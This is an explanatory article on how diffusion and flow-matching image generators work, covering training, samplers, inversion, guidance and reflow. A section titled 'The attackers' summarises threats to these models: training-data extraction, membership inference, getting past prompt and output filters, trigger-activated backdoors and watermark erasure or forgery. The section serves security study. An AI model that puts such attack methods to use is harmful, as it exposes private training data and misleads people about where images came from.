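# Diffusion and flow-matching models: how they generate, what they memorise and how they can be manipulated

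## What are diffusion and flow models, and who might attack them?

Diffusion and flow-matching models are closely related families of generative models, which are machine-learning systems that produce new data resembling their training data. Both start from random noise and turn it, in small steps, into an image, a video, a sound recording or a molecular structure. A neural network computes the change at each step. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for anyone to download in August 2022, introduced many people to diffusion, and its third version switched to flow matching in 2024. The two families differ in how they blend noise with data during training and in what the network predicts, but they are otherwise mostly the same.

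### Generation as sampling

A request for a picture of a dog has no single correct answer. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes to an MIT course, uses this example to describe image generation in terms of probability. Every possible image has a probability, which is high for images that look like dogs and close to zero for television static. These probabilities make up the data distribution, and generating an image means drawing a sample from it. The same definition applies to any data that a list of numbers can represent. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels is a vector x of about three million numbers, a video is a series of such vectors, and a molecule can be three coordinates for each atom.

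Nobody can write down the data distribution. Developers have only a finite set of examples from it, such as pictures from the web or the few hundred thousand protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, and they use this training set to approximate the distribution. A larger set gives a better approximation. A program that picked a stored training photograph at random would sample perfectly from the training set, but it would be useless as a generator and would expose every private picture in the set to its users. A useful model has to assign high probability to images outside the training set.

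Given a prompt such as "a cat blowing out birthday candles", the model samples from a narrower distribution, that of images conditional on the text. Developers train the model on pairs of images and captions so that one network can handle every prompt.

### The parts of a generator

The central part, the denoising network, receives a noisy sample, the current noise level and the prompt, and returns an array of the same size as the sample. In many diffusion models this array is an estimate of the noise, while in flow models it is a velocity, which gives the direction and speed at which the sample should move. Most early systems used a U-Net, a convolutional network that first shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. In an example from Holderrieth and Erives, a 256 × 256 image with three colour channels becomes a 32 × 32 grid with 512 channels before it returns to full size. Many newer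 systems instead use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. An operation called attention then lets each patch take in information from the other patches and from the prompt.

Working on three million numbers at every step takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the whole process into the compressed space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a shorter code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. The space of codes is called the latent space. A 1024 × 1024 image might shrink to 3 × 64 × 64 numbers, 256 times fewer. Developers train the autoencoder first, encode the training images, and then train the denoising network on the codes alone. At the end of generation,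 the decoder turns the finished code into pixels. Holderrieth and Erives say that nearly all leading image and video generators now work this way, and that quality therefore also depends on the autoencoder. Detail that the autoencoder discards never reaches the denoising network, so anyone who hides a signal in an image's pixels, whether to protect the image or to mark its origin, has to account for the compression too.

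The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. A common choice is CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three text encoders, including CLIP, which gives a coarse summary of the prompt, and Google's T5-XXL, which keeps more of the detail.

The last part, the sampler, is the numerical procedure that applies the network repeatedly, and it usually has no learned weights. The simplest sampler, Euler's method, evaluates the network once, takes a short straight step in the direction the network gives, and repeats. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that the sampler can be chosen separately from training. With deterministic sampling, models trained in the same way as earlier diffusion models produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. When the sampler is deterministic,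 the starting noise completely determines the result, and running the steps backwards gives an estimate of the noise behind an existing image.

Two published designs show the scale of these models. Stable Diffusion 3 has 8 billion parameters in its largest version and takes 50 Euler steps per image. It uses guidance, which strengthens the effect of the prompt by extrapolating from the network's unprompted prediction past its prompted one. Movie Gen Video, Meta's video generator, has 30 billion parameters, and its autoencoder shrinks a clip eightfold in height, in width and in time.

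### Training loss, held-out data and FID

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the training loss. In the diffusion model described in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), each training step mixes a training image x with a vector ε of random Gaussian noise, at a random noise level, and the network computes an estimate ε̂ of the noise from the mixture. The loss is the average of ‖ε − ε̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of ε and ε̂. Flow models use the same kind of squared error, but their target is a velocity.

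This loss does not fall to zero even for a perfect network, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image and the best guess is an average over them. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, make the same point about flows and conclude that the squared error alone gives no baseline for judging convergence. Comparing losses is usually more informative, and the most important comparison here is between the training images and held-out data, which are examples from the same source that the developers kept out of training. A model that does clearly better on its training images than on held-out ones has picked up something specific to the training images.

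Ho and colleagues compared how well their model compresses training images and held-out test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They calculated that storing an image without loss would take, on average, at most 3.72 bits per colour value for training images and 3.75 for test images, a gap of less than 1%. This is reassuring about the model as a whole but much weaker evidence about any particular photograph, because an average over tens of thousands of images would barely change if the model had stored a handful of them almost whole.

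The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to evaluate generative adversarial networks, or GANs, an older kind of image generator. The evaluator feeds a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify images, and records its internal features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in the two sets:

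FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets match in mean and covariance. FID describes a collection of images, not a single image, and it does not penalise copying. A program that returned the entire training set would score zero against that set. The score therefore depends on which real images are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 against the CIFAR-10 training images, the standard practice, and 5.24 against the test images. Part of that difference probably comes from sample size, because the test set is five times smaller and FID tends to be higher on smaller sets, so the difference is not a safe measure of copying.

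### From a physics analogy to commercial products

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), using an idea from statistical physics. They slowly destroyed the structure in data through many small random changes and trained a model to reverse them. Small steps make this feasible because when a step adds only a little Gaussian noise, its reversal is also approximately Gaussian, so the model only has to supply a mean and a variance. They tested the method on modest datasets, including handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and pictures of tree bark. In one test, the data were strings of zeros with a pulse at every fifth position, and the generated strings were identical to training strings. This was correct because only five such strings exist, and reproducing training data is a fault only when the distribution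 contains much more than the training set.

The method attracted little notice as an image generator for five years, until 2020, when Ho and colleagues combined it with a U-Net, 1,000 noise levels and the simple noise-prediction loss described above. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) placed this model and a parallel line of work in one continuous-time framework. It showed that the random generating process has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution of results. Its models lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 2.20 and produced images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Latent diffusion followed at the end of 2021 and reduced the computation needed.

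Three groups introduced flow matching in preprints in September and October 2022, all published at conferences in 2023. All three train a network to match a velocity by least squares, without simulating the whole path from noise to data during training. In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed that the method includes the paths of existing diffusion models as special cases, and found that straight paths made both training and sampling faster. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, gave the straight-line version its common name, rectified flow. They reached an FID of 4.85 (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 with a single step, while Ho and colleagues had reached 3.17 with 1,000 steps. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden allowed a wide choice of curves between noise and data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*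 (2024) applied the straight-line method to a large image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.

In early 2026, Holderrieth and Erives described diffusion and flow models as the backbone of the best image, audio and video generators. Their examples include Google's image generator Nano Banana and video model Veo 3, and Black Forest Labs' image generator FLUX. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is also a diffusion model. Related methods generate text by replacing symbols instead of adding or removing Gaussian noise. Makers of closed systems often do not disclose the design, so an outsider's classification of a commercial product is less certain than one of Stable Diffusion 3 or Movie Gen, whose makers published technical papers. The lack of disclosure also affects security researchers, who often test open models and can only infer how closed ones would behave.

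### The attackers

What an attacker can do depends first on their access to the model. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, distinguishes three levels. A black-box attacker can only query the model and see the finished images, which the survey describes as the hardest and most realistic setting. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows the architecture, as anyone can by downloading an open model. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but can see what the network produces at the intermediate steps.

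Some attackers act earlier, by influencing the training data or weights that other people will use. They may plant images on websites where developers collect data, or publish an altered copy of a popular model. If a generator is built from separately trained parts, attackers can target more than one of them. A developer who uses a ready-made text encoder or autoencoder inherits any tampering with it, even if the denoising network is sound.

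Attackers differ in their aims as well as their access. An attacker after private data may attempt extraction, which means recovering a near-copy of a training item, or membership inference, which means determining only whether a given item was in the training set. If the training set consists of scans from one clinic, membership alone reveals that a person was a patient there. Extraction can work with queries alone. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues recount, researchers generated 500 images for each selected prompt and looked for suspiciously similar outputs.

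Other attackers want forbidden content, such as sexual images of real people. Services commonly screen the prompt before generation and the image after it, and a black-box attacker has to get past both screens. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these screens, so any protection meant to work after release has to be built into the weights.

An attacker who wants hidden control puts a backdoor into the model, which changes its behaviour only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular word or a pattern in the starting noise. Without the trigger, the model works normally, and ordinary quality tests can miss the change. The person who later uses the model, not the attacker, then generates the image.

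An attacker's aim and access to the model limit each other, as the tables in Wei and colleagues' survey show. Five of the eleven membership-inference attacks listed there require grey-box access, so they don't work as described against a service that returns only finished images. Four need only queries, and two have both black-box and white-box versions. All five listed backdoor attacks assume white-box access, which an attacker has when they train or alter the model before passing it on.

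Some attackers want to deceive viewers about an image's provenance, or where it came from. They may want to pass off a generated picture as a photograph, to pass off a genuine photograph as a fake, or to attribute one company's output to another company's model. Some of these attacks need no access to the generator. If a company embeds an invisible mark in everything its model generates, an attacker can try to erase the mark from a finished picture or copy it onto a genuine photograph.

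## How does a diffusion model learn to reverse noise?

Diffusion training turns plain images into a prediction task by adding random noise to them. The correct answers are known because the training process generates the noise itself.

### The forward process

At noising step t, the noisy version of a data sample x is

x_t = a·x + s·ε

where ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers of the same size as x. The weights a and s depend only on t. As t rises from 0 to T, a falls from 1 to nearly 0 and s rises from 0 to nearly 1. In the most common version a² + s² = 1, which keeps the overall variance roughly constant.

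Ho and colleagues, whose model most researchers call DDPM after the title of the paper, define the process one small step at a time. Each step shrinks the current sample slightly and adds a little fresh noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε_t

Their β_t grows evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the thousandth. A single draw of ε is enough to compute x_t for any t, without running the earlier steps, because a sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. After two steps, the weight on x is √((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)), and the noise has variance (1 − β₂)β₁ + β₂, which equals 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂). The pattern continues, so a² is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, and s² is 1 − a². On this schedule, image and noise have equal weight at about step 260, and by step 1,000 a is only about 0.006.

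### Training by predicting the noise

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a clean sample x from the training set.
2. Draw a noising step t at random between 1 and T.
3. Draw the noise ε and compute x_t = a·x + s·ε.
4. Give x_t and t to the network, which returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce ‖ε − ε̂‖².

Training never runs the generating process, so an example needs only one estimate from the network, however many steps the sampler will later take.

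Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training data. The bound leads to the same squared error, but with a different weight at each noise level. They found that dropping the weights, which puts less emphasis on almost clean images, improved image quality on CIFAR-10, lowering the FID from 13.51 to 3.17. It also made the model fit the data distribution slightly worse, as the upper bound for storing a test image rose from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value.

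### What least squares learns

Many combinations of clean image and noise give the same x_t, so the network usually can't recover the true ε. The squared error determines which compromise it learns. Let m be the average of ε over all those combinations, weighted by their probability. For any guess c,

E[‖ε − c‖² | x_t] = E[‖ε − m‖² | x_t] + ‖m − c‖²

where E[… | x_t] denotes the same weighted average. There is no cross term because ε − m averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when c = m. The best possible network therefore returns the average noise, and the first term is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes.

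Rearranging the forward formula turns the average noise into the average clean sample, which is the denoised estimate:

x̂ = (x_t − s·ε̂)/a

When x_t is almost pure noise, it could have come from nearly any image in the data distribution, so the estimate x̂ is a blur close to the average of them all. With less noise, fewer images remain plausible and x̂ becomes sharper.

The same prediction also gives the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy data. If the clean sample were known, x_t would follow a Gaussian distribution centred on a·x with variance s², and the gradient of its log-probability would be −(x_t − a·x)/s², or −ε/s. Holderrieth and Erives show that the score of the full noisy distribution is the average of these gradients, with the same weights as before. Hence

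∇log p_t(x_t) = −ε̂/s = (a·x̂ − x_t)/s²

Here p_t is the probability density of the noisy data at step t. The score points in the opposite direction to the predicted noise. Given x_t, a and s, any one of the three quantities determines the other two, and a similar formula gives the velocity in a flow model.

The three are mathematically equivalent, but a network's errors grow by different amounts in each conversion. At the last step of Ho and colleagues' schedule, an error of 0.01 in the predicted noise becomes an error of about 1.6 in the denoised estimate, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. On almost clean images, where s is small, converting to the score magnifies the error. Ho and colleagues also tried training a network to predict x directly, but this gave worse images in early experiments.

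The score lets a model avoid a sum over every possible image, which nobody can compute. A model of the probabilities themselves would need that sum as a normalising constant, to make the probabilities add up to one. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that this constant disappears from the score, which is the gradient of the log probability. A sampler can therefore move towards more probable images without knowing how probable any of them is.

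The score of clean data alone would still guide sampling poorly. Lai and colleagues describe an older method, Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little noise. This method can take extremely long to move between separate clusters of probable images. Heavy noise merges the clusters, so a diffusion sampler starts at high noise, where it can move easily, and settles into a cluster as the noise falls.

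### The random reverse process

If the forward steps become infinitely small and numerous, they form a stochastic differential equation, which describes motion with a continuous supply of random kicks:

dx = −½β(t)·x dt + √β(t) dw

The term dw is a Gaussian kick whose variance is the length of the time interval. Yang Song and colleagues, who introduced this continuous-time view, used a 1982 theorem by Brian Anderson to reverse it:

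dx = [−½β(t)·x − β(t)·∇log p_t(x)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

Time now runs from T down to 0, so dt is negative, and dw̄ is the random kick at each backward step. The first term undoes the shrinking, the score term pushes the sample towards more probable data, and the last term adds fresh noise. The network estimates the score, which is the only unknown in the equation.

The DDPM sampler is a version of this equation with finite steps. It starts from pure noise x_T and repeats

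x_{t−1} = (x_t − (β_t/s)·ε̂)/√(1 − β_t) + σ_t·z

where z is new Gaussian noise, which the sampler leaves out at the last step. Each update subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and then adds some noise back. Adding noise while trying to remove it may look odd. But many slightly cleaner images could have led to x_t, and to reproduce the right distribution the sampler has to pick one of them at random. Ho and colleagues tried σ_t² = β_t and a somewhat smaller value, with similar results.

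The method is slow because each of the 1,000 updates needs the output of the one before. Jiaming Song and colleagues, who developed the faster deterministic sampler DDIM, estimated that generating 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card takes about 20 hours with a DDPM and less than a minute with a GAN.

### The deterministic process

The deterministic counterpart that Yang Song and colleagues found is the probability-flow equation:

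dx = [−½β(t)·x − ½β(t)·∇log p_t(x)] dt

The deterministic equation has half the score term of the random equation and no noise. Individual samples follow different paths under the two equations, but their distribution is the same at every t. Noise spreads samples from crowded regions into sparse ones, and half of the score term in the random equation only cancels this spreading, so removing both leaves the distribution unchanged. Holderrieth and Erives extend the argument to any amount of added noise, provided the score term changes to match. In theory all these samplers are equally good, but with imperfect networks and finite steps, developers find the best amount of noise by trial.

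DDIM is a practical deterministic sampler. To move from step t to an earlier step with weights a′ and s′, it computes the denoised estimate and mixes the predicted noise back in at the lower level:

x_{t′} = a′·x̂ + s′·ε̂

The earlier step can be hundreds of steps away. Jiaming Song and colleagues justify the jump by noting that the training loss depends only on how x_t relates to x, and never on how one noisy version relates to the next. The same trained network therefore fits many different reverse processes. A more general formula covers the random ones too:

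x_{t′} = a′·x̂ + √(s′² − σ²)·ε̂ + σ·z

Setting σ = 0 gives DDIM, and a particular positive value gives DDPM. The table shows their FID scores on CIFAR-10 (lower is better), all from the same network. The two columns for random sampling correspond to the two noise sizes that Ho and colleagues tried.

| Steps | Deterministic (DDIM) | Random, smaller noise | Random, larger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.36 | 41.07 | 367.43 |
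| 20 | 6.84 | 18.36 | 133.37 |
| 50 | 4.67 | 8.01 | 32.72 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 5.78 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.73 | 3.17 |

The deterministic sampler is far better with few steps, but the random sampler with the larger noise is better with 1,000. A likely reason is that fresh noise, together with the score term that balances it, removes some of the errors from earlier steps, while a deterministic path carries them to the end. An experiment by Yang Song and colleagues supports this. At 1,000 steps, their deterministic sampler had an FID of 3.59 on a DDPM-type model. Doubling the number of steps lowered it to 3.23, but using the same extra computation for a small random correction after each step lowered it to 3.06.

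The deterministic sampler has other advantages. Jiaming Song and colleagues found that sampling from the same noise in 20 steps or 1,000 steps often gave images with the same main features and only minor differences. Blending two starting noises gives images that change gradually from one subject to the other, while the random sampler can turn a single starting noise x_T into very different images. The probability-flow equation can also be used to calculate the exact probability density that the model assigns to any image, whereas the DDPM derivation gives only a bound.

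### Inversion

Inversion estimates a finished image's starting noise by applying the deterministic DDIM update with t rising instead of falling. A random sampler cannot be inverted this way because its result also depends on the fresh noise z added during sampling, which cannot be recovered from the image. Adding noise with the forward formula cannot replace inversion, because it produces one of many noisy versions of the image, and a sampler that starts from it will generally end at a different picture.

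Inversion is approximate when the steps are finite. Undoing a step exactly requires the noise estimate at the point the sampler is trying to recover, but the sampler has to use the estimate at the point it has reached. Jiaming Song and colleagues inverted CIFAR-10 test images and regenerated them from the recovered noise. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. The first figure corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the brightness range, and the last to about 1%.

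The noise recovered from an image depends little on the network used. Yang Song and colleagues point out that the forward process has no trainable parts, so the data distribution alone determines which noise corresponds to which image. Two perfectly trained models of the same distribution would recover the same noise from an image, even with different architectures. Real models agree only to the extent that their score estimates do.

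### An example with two data points

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely numbers, −1 and +1. Suppose also that the noisy value x_t is 0.5 at the noise level where a = 0.8 and s = 0.6, which DDPM reaches at about step 207.

If the clean value was +1, the noise was (0.5 − 0.8)/0.6 = −0.5. If it was −1, the noise was (0.5 + 0.8)/0.6 = 2.167. A Gaussian variable is about 9.2 times as likely to be near −0.5 as near 2.167, so the clean value was +1 with a probability of 90.2% and −1 with a probability of 9.8%. The denoised estimate is the weighted average, 0.902 − 0.098 = 0.804. For these data the general formula is

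x̂ = tanh(a·x_t/s²) = tanh(0.4/0.36) = 0.804

The other two quantities follow from the conversions:

ε̂ = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.804)/0.6 = −0.239

score = −ε̂/s = 0.239/0.6 = 0.399

The score is positive, so noisy values slightly above 0.5 are more probable than 0.5 itself. The denoised estimate is 0.804 and the predicted noise is −0.239, but the clean number and the noise behind this x_t can never take those values. Even a perfect network has an average squared error of 0.63 here.

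Now take one DDIM step to a lower noise level with a′ = 0.96 and s′ = 0.28, at about step 86:

x_{t′} = 0.96 × 0.804 + 0.28 × (−0.239) = 0.705

At this noise level, the denoised estimate is tanh(0.96 × 0.705/0.0784), which differs from 1 by less than one part in ten million. A second step, to zero noise, therefore ends at +1. Going straight from 0.5 to zero noise would end at 0.804, which is not in the data. For images, the equivalent of 0.804 is a blurred mixture of several pictures.

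A random DDPM-type update over the same interval gives 0.746 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.258. The result falls below zero, towards −1, about once in 500 tries, although the true chance that the clean value was −1 is almost 10%. The interval is too long for this kind of update because, given x_t, the possible values at step 86 form two separate groups, around 0.91 and −0.72. A single Gaussian with the right average can't represent both groups. With many small steps, each reversal is close to Gaussian, and the random sampler ends at −1 with the correct probability of almost 10%.

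The exact deterministic process always ends at +1 from any positive value, such as 0.5, and at −1 from any negative value. Half of all starting noises are positive, so half of the samples still end at +1 and half at −1.

Reversing the DDIM step from 0.705 shows the error that long steps cause. The denoised estimate there is almost exactly 1 and the predicted noise is −0.91, so stepping back gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.91), or about 0.25, instead of the original 0.5. Smaller steps would reduce this error. Two isolated data points are also an extreme case, because all positive paths meet at exactly +1 and the starting noise can no longer be recovered from the final number. A smooth equation with bounded slopes keeps separate paths apart, though it may bring them very close together.

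Returning only −1 and +1 is correct for this tiny dataset, but a model that reached the exact optimum on any finite training set would also return only its training examples.

### Guidance

A network that simply takes the prompt y as an input often produces images that match it poorly. The formula for guidance starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the prompted score into two parts:

∇log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇log p_t(x_t) + ∇log p_t(y | x_t)

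The second part points towards images that fit the prompt better, and multiplying it by a number w greater than 1 gives the prompt more influence. The earliest version of this idea, classifier guidance, estimated the second part with a separate image classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. Their method blanks out the label or caption in a random share of training examples, so that one network learns both prompted and unprompted predictions. The difference between the two takes the classifier's place:

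ε̃ = ε̂(no prompt) + w·[ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

At w = 1 the guided prediction is the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond that. (Ho and Salimans use w for only the amount above 1, so their w = 0.3 is w = 1.3 here.) Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels during training worked about equally well, while blanking 50% was consistently worse. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes classifier-free guidance as a standard way to control diffusion models.

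Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by category, at 128 × 128 pixels and with 256 steps. Besides FID, they report the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier confidently recognises what the generated images contain.

| Guidance w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
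| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both measures. More guidance makes individual images easier to recognise, but the collection as a whole becomes less varied and less like the real photographs. Holderrieth and Erives say that almost all AI-generated images and videos rely on a w of at least 4, well above the value that gave the best FID in this experiment. They call the method a heuristic because, for w above 1, it no longer samples from the distribution of images that fit the prompt.

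In the two-point example, the estimate is 0.804 without a prompt and exactly 1 with a prompt for +1. With w = 4, the guided estimate is 0.804 + 4 × (1 − 0.804), or about 1.59, which is far outside the data. The oversaturated colours that Ho and Salimans saw in strongly guided images may be a similar overshoot.

Guidance also slows generation, because each step needs both a prompted and an unprompted prediction. Ho and Salimans were more concerned about the loss of variety, which could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

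## How does flow matching work, and how does it differ from diffusion?

Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity at every point between noise and data. It specifies the route from noise to data directly, whereas a diffusion model reverses a process that turns data into noise.

### The velocity field

A flow model treats a sample as a moving point. The data share λ serves as time, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data, and the velocity field v determines how the point moves:

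dx_λ/dλ = v(x_λ, λ)

The starting point x_0 is a vector ε of Gaussian noise, and nothing after that is random. As Holderrieth and Erives explain, this kind of equation has exactly one solution from each starting point if the slopes of the field are bounded, which holds for the neural networks that developers use. Two paths therefore never cross, because the point where they met would have two velocities at once.

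Continuous normalising flows, introduced in 2018, already used this equation. Developers trained them to maximise the probability of the training data, which meant solving the equation and differentiating through the solution during training. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024) write in *Flow Matching Guide and Code* that this heavy computation led researchers to look for a training method that avoids solving the equation. Liu and colleagues point out a second problem. Infinitely many fields turn the same noise into the same data along different routes, and the older training method does not determine which one the model learns.

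Flow matching solves both problems by fixing in advance how the samples should be distributed at every λ. In rectified flow, the usual version, they should be distributed like the mixture

x_λ = (1 − λ)ε + λx

where the data sample x and the noise ε are drawn independently.

### Training on straight lines

For a single data sample x, the field moves each point in a straight line from its noise ε to x, at the constant velocity x − ε. In terms of the current position x_λ, this velocity is (x − x_λ)/(1 − λ). A model with this field would generate x every time.

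For a whole data distribution, many lines pass through or near each point. The field that produces the right distribution is the average of their velocities, weighted by probability:

v(x_λ, λ) = E[x − ε | x_λ]

The average is enough because the density in a small region changes only through the net flow of probability across its boundary. That flow depends on the average velocity of the points there, so moving every point at the average velocity for its location produces the same density at every λ. Individual points end up in different places, but their overall distribution is the same.

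Nobody can compute this average for real images, because it requires the probability of every clean image that x_λ could have come from. Using the training set in place of the data distribution would make the average computable, but each evaluation would require summing over the whole set.

Conditional flow matching avoids computing the average velocity by training the network on one line at a time, with x − ε as the target. The best possible network then returns the average velocity, by the same least-squares argument as for noise prediction. Holderrieth and Erives prove that this loss differs from the loss that uses the true velocity field only by a constant that does not depend on the network, so their gradients are identical.

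Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a clean sample x from the training set.
2. Draw a data share λ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Draw the noise ε and compute x_λ = (1 − λ)ε + λx.
4. Give x_λ and λ to the network, which returns a velocity v̂.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce ‖v̂ − (x − ε)‖².

Sampling with Euler's method in N steps is just as short:

1. Draw the starting noise x_0 and set λ = 0.
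2. Replace x_λ with x_λ + v̂(x_λ, λ)/N and increase λ by 1/N.
3. Repeat step 2 until λ = 1, and return the result.

More accurate solvers evaluate the network more than once per step. Heun's method, for example, takes a trial Euler step, then redoes it using the average of the velocities at its start and end.

### Why diffusion and flow matching are the same model

*Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* (Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2025) shows that diffusion and flow matching correspond to the same generative model when the starting distribution is Gaussian, with different noise schedules and loss weightings. Developers can therefore use them interchangeably in that case.

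The conversion takes a few lines of algebra. Divide the noisy diffusion sample x_t = a·x + s·ε by a + s. The result is a flow mixture with data share λ = a/(a + s). Dividing by a known number loses no information, so the possible clean images and their probabilities stay the same, and so does the denoised estimate x̂. The velocity follows from it:

v = x̂ − ε̂ = (x̂ − x_λ)/(1 − λ)

The samplers also match. A step of DDIM, the deterministic diffusion sampler, gives a′·x̂ + s′·ε̂. Dividing this by a′ + s′ gives λ′·x̂ + (1 − λ′)·ε̂, which equals x_λ + (λ′ − λ)·v, an Euler step of the flow model from λ to λ′.

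The two-point example shows the conversion in numbers. The data were −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the noisy diffusion value was 0.5 at a = 0.8 and s = 0.6. The corresponding data share is 0.8/1.4 = 4/7, and the noisy value becomes 0.5/1.4 = 0.357. For these data, the denoised estimate at a given λ is

x̂ = tanh(λ·x_λ/(1 − λ)²) = tanh(0.204/0.184) = 0.804

which is the same as before. The velocity is

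v = (0.804 − 0.357)/(3/7) = 1.044

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) gives a formula for this dataset's velocity field that yields the same value.

The velocity at this point is again an average that no training example has. The line through the point has a velocity of 1.5 if the clean value was +1 and −3.167 if it was −1. These two cases have probabilities of 90.2% and 9.8%, so the average velocity is 1.044.

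The earlier DDIM step went from 0.5 to 0.705, at a′ = 0.96 and s′ = 0.28. In the flow model, the same step takes λ from 0.571 to λ′ = 0.774. It ends at 0.357 + 0.203 × 1.044 = 0.569, and multiplying by a′ + s′ = 1.24 gives 0.705 again.

The predicted velocity v̂ can also be converted to a denoised estimate, x_λ + (1 − λ)v̂, to predicted noise, x_λ − λv̂, or to a score, (λv̂ − x_λ)/(1 − λ). Since λ lies between 0 and 1, an error in the velocity never grows in either of the first two conversions. This is an advantage over predicting the noise when the sample is almost pure noise. Converting a velocity to a score, however, magnifies errors near clean data.

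The equivalence applies to ideal models, but the choice of loss can still affect training. In their original 2022 paper, Lipman and colleagues trained models on the usual diffusion paths with the flow-matching loss and found this more stable than the existing score-matching method.

### Straight training lines and curved paths

Flow matching generally generates images along curved paths, although people often say the paths are straight. The model is trained on straight lines between noise and data. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that these lines may cross when the noise and data are drawn independently. A velocity field allows no crossings, so the learned paths have to bend where the training lines intersect. When Lipman and colleagues wrote that their paths "are guaranteed to stay straight", they were describing motion towards a single data sample.

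In the two-point example, the path that passes through 0.357 at λ = 4/7 starts from a noise value of 0.376. At λ = 0, the noisy value contains no information about the data, so the best estimate of the clean value is the overall average, 0. The path therefore starts by moving towards 0, with a velocity of −0.376. It falls to about 0.28 at λ = 0.39, then rises to +1, where its velocity is about 1.54. A straight path from 0.376 to +1 would have a constant velocity of 0.624.

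This curvature is why sampling takes several steps. From a noise value of 0.376, a single Euler step ends at 0, two steps end at 0.36 and four end at 0.999. With a perfect network, a single step from any starting noise ends at the average of the entire data distribution, which is 0 here. *GenSBI* (2026), a paper on software for estimating the parameters of scientific simulations, also attributes the need for several steps to averaging over many straight lines, and says that 10 to 50 steps are typical in its field.

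Training on straight lines does not always give the straightest learned paths. If the data followed a standard Gaussian distribution, a diffusion process with a² + s² = 1 would leave every point where it started, which is ideal. A rectified flow would shrink each point to 71% of its starting value at λ = 0.5 and then return it to that value.

### Reflow

Liu and colleagues introduced a procedure called reflow to straighten the paths. It has two steps:

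1. Draw many noise vectors, generate a sample from each with the trained flow model, and keep each noise vector together with its result.
2. Train a new flow model on straight lines between these pairs, instead of between independently drawn noise and data.

In the two-point example, the first model sends all positive noise to +1 and all negative noise to −1. The lines joining each noise point to its data point do not cross before they reach the data, so the second model's paths are exactly straight. One Euler step from 0.376 now ends at +1. The average squared distance between paired noise and data falls from 2 to 0.40. The new field's starting velocity jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, which a real network could only approximate.

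One round is enough here because the data are one-dimensional. Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result for the general case. They measure curvature by the average squared difference between a path's velocity and the constant velocity of a straight path. At least one of the first K rounds produces a flow whose curvature is no greater than the average squared length of the original training lines divided by K. They also prove that reflow never increases the average distance between noise and its paired data. They recommend only a few rounds, because errors carry over from each model to the next. Lai and colleagues also describe reflow as reducing curvature without forcing the paths to be straight.

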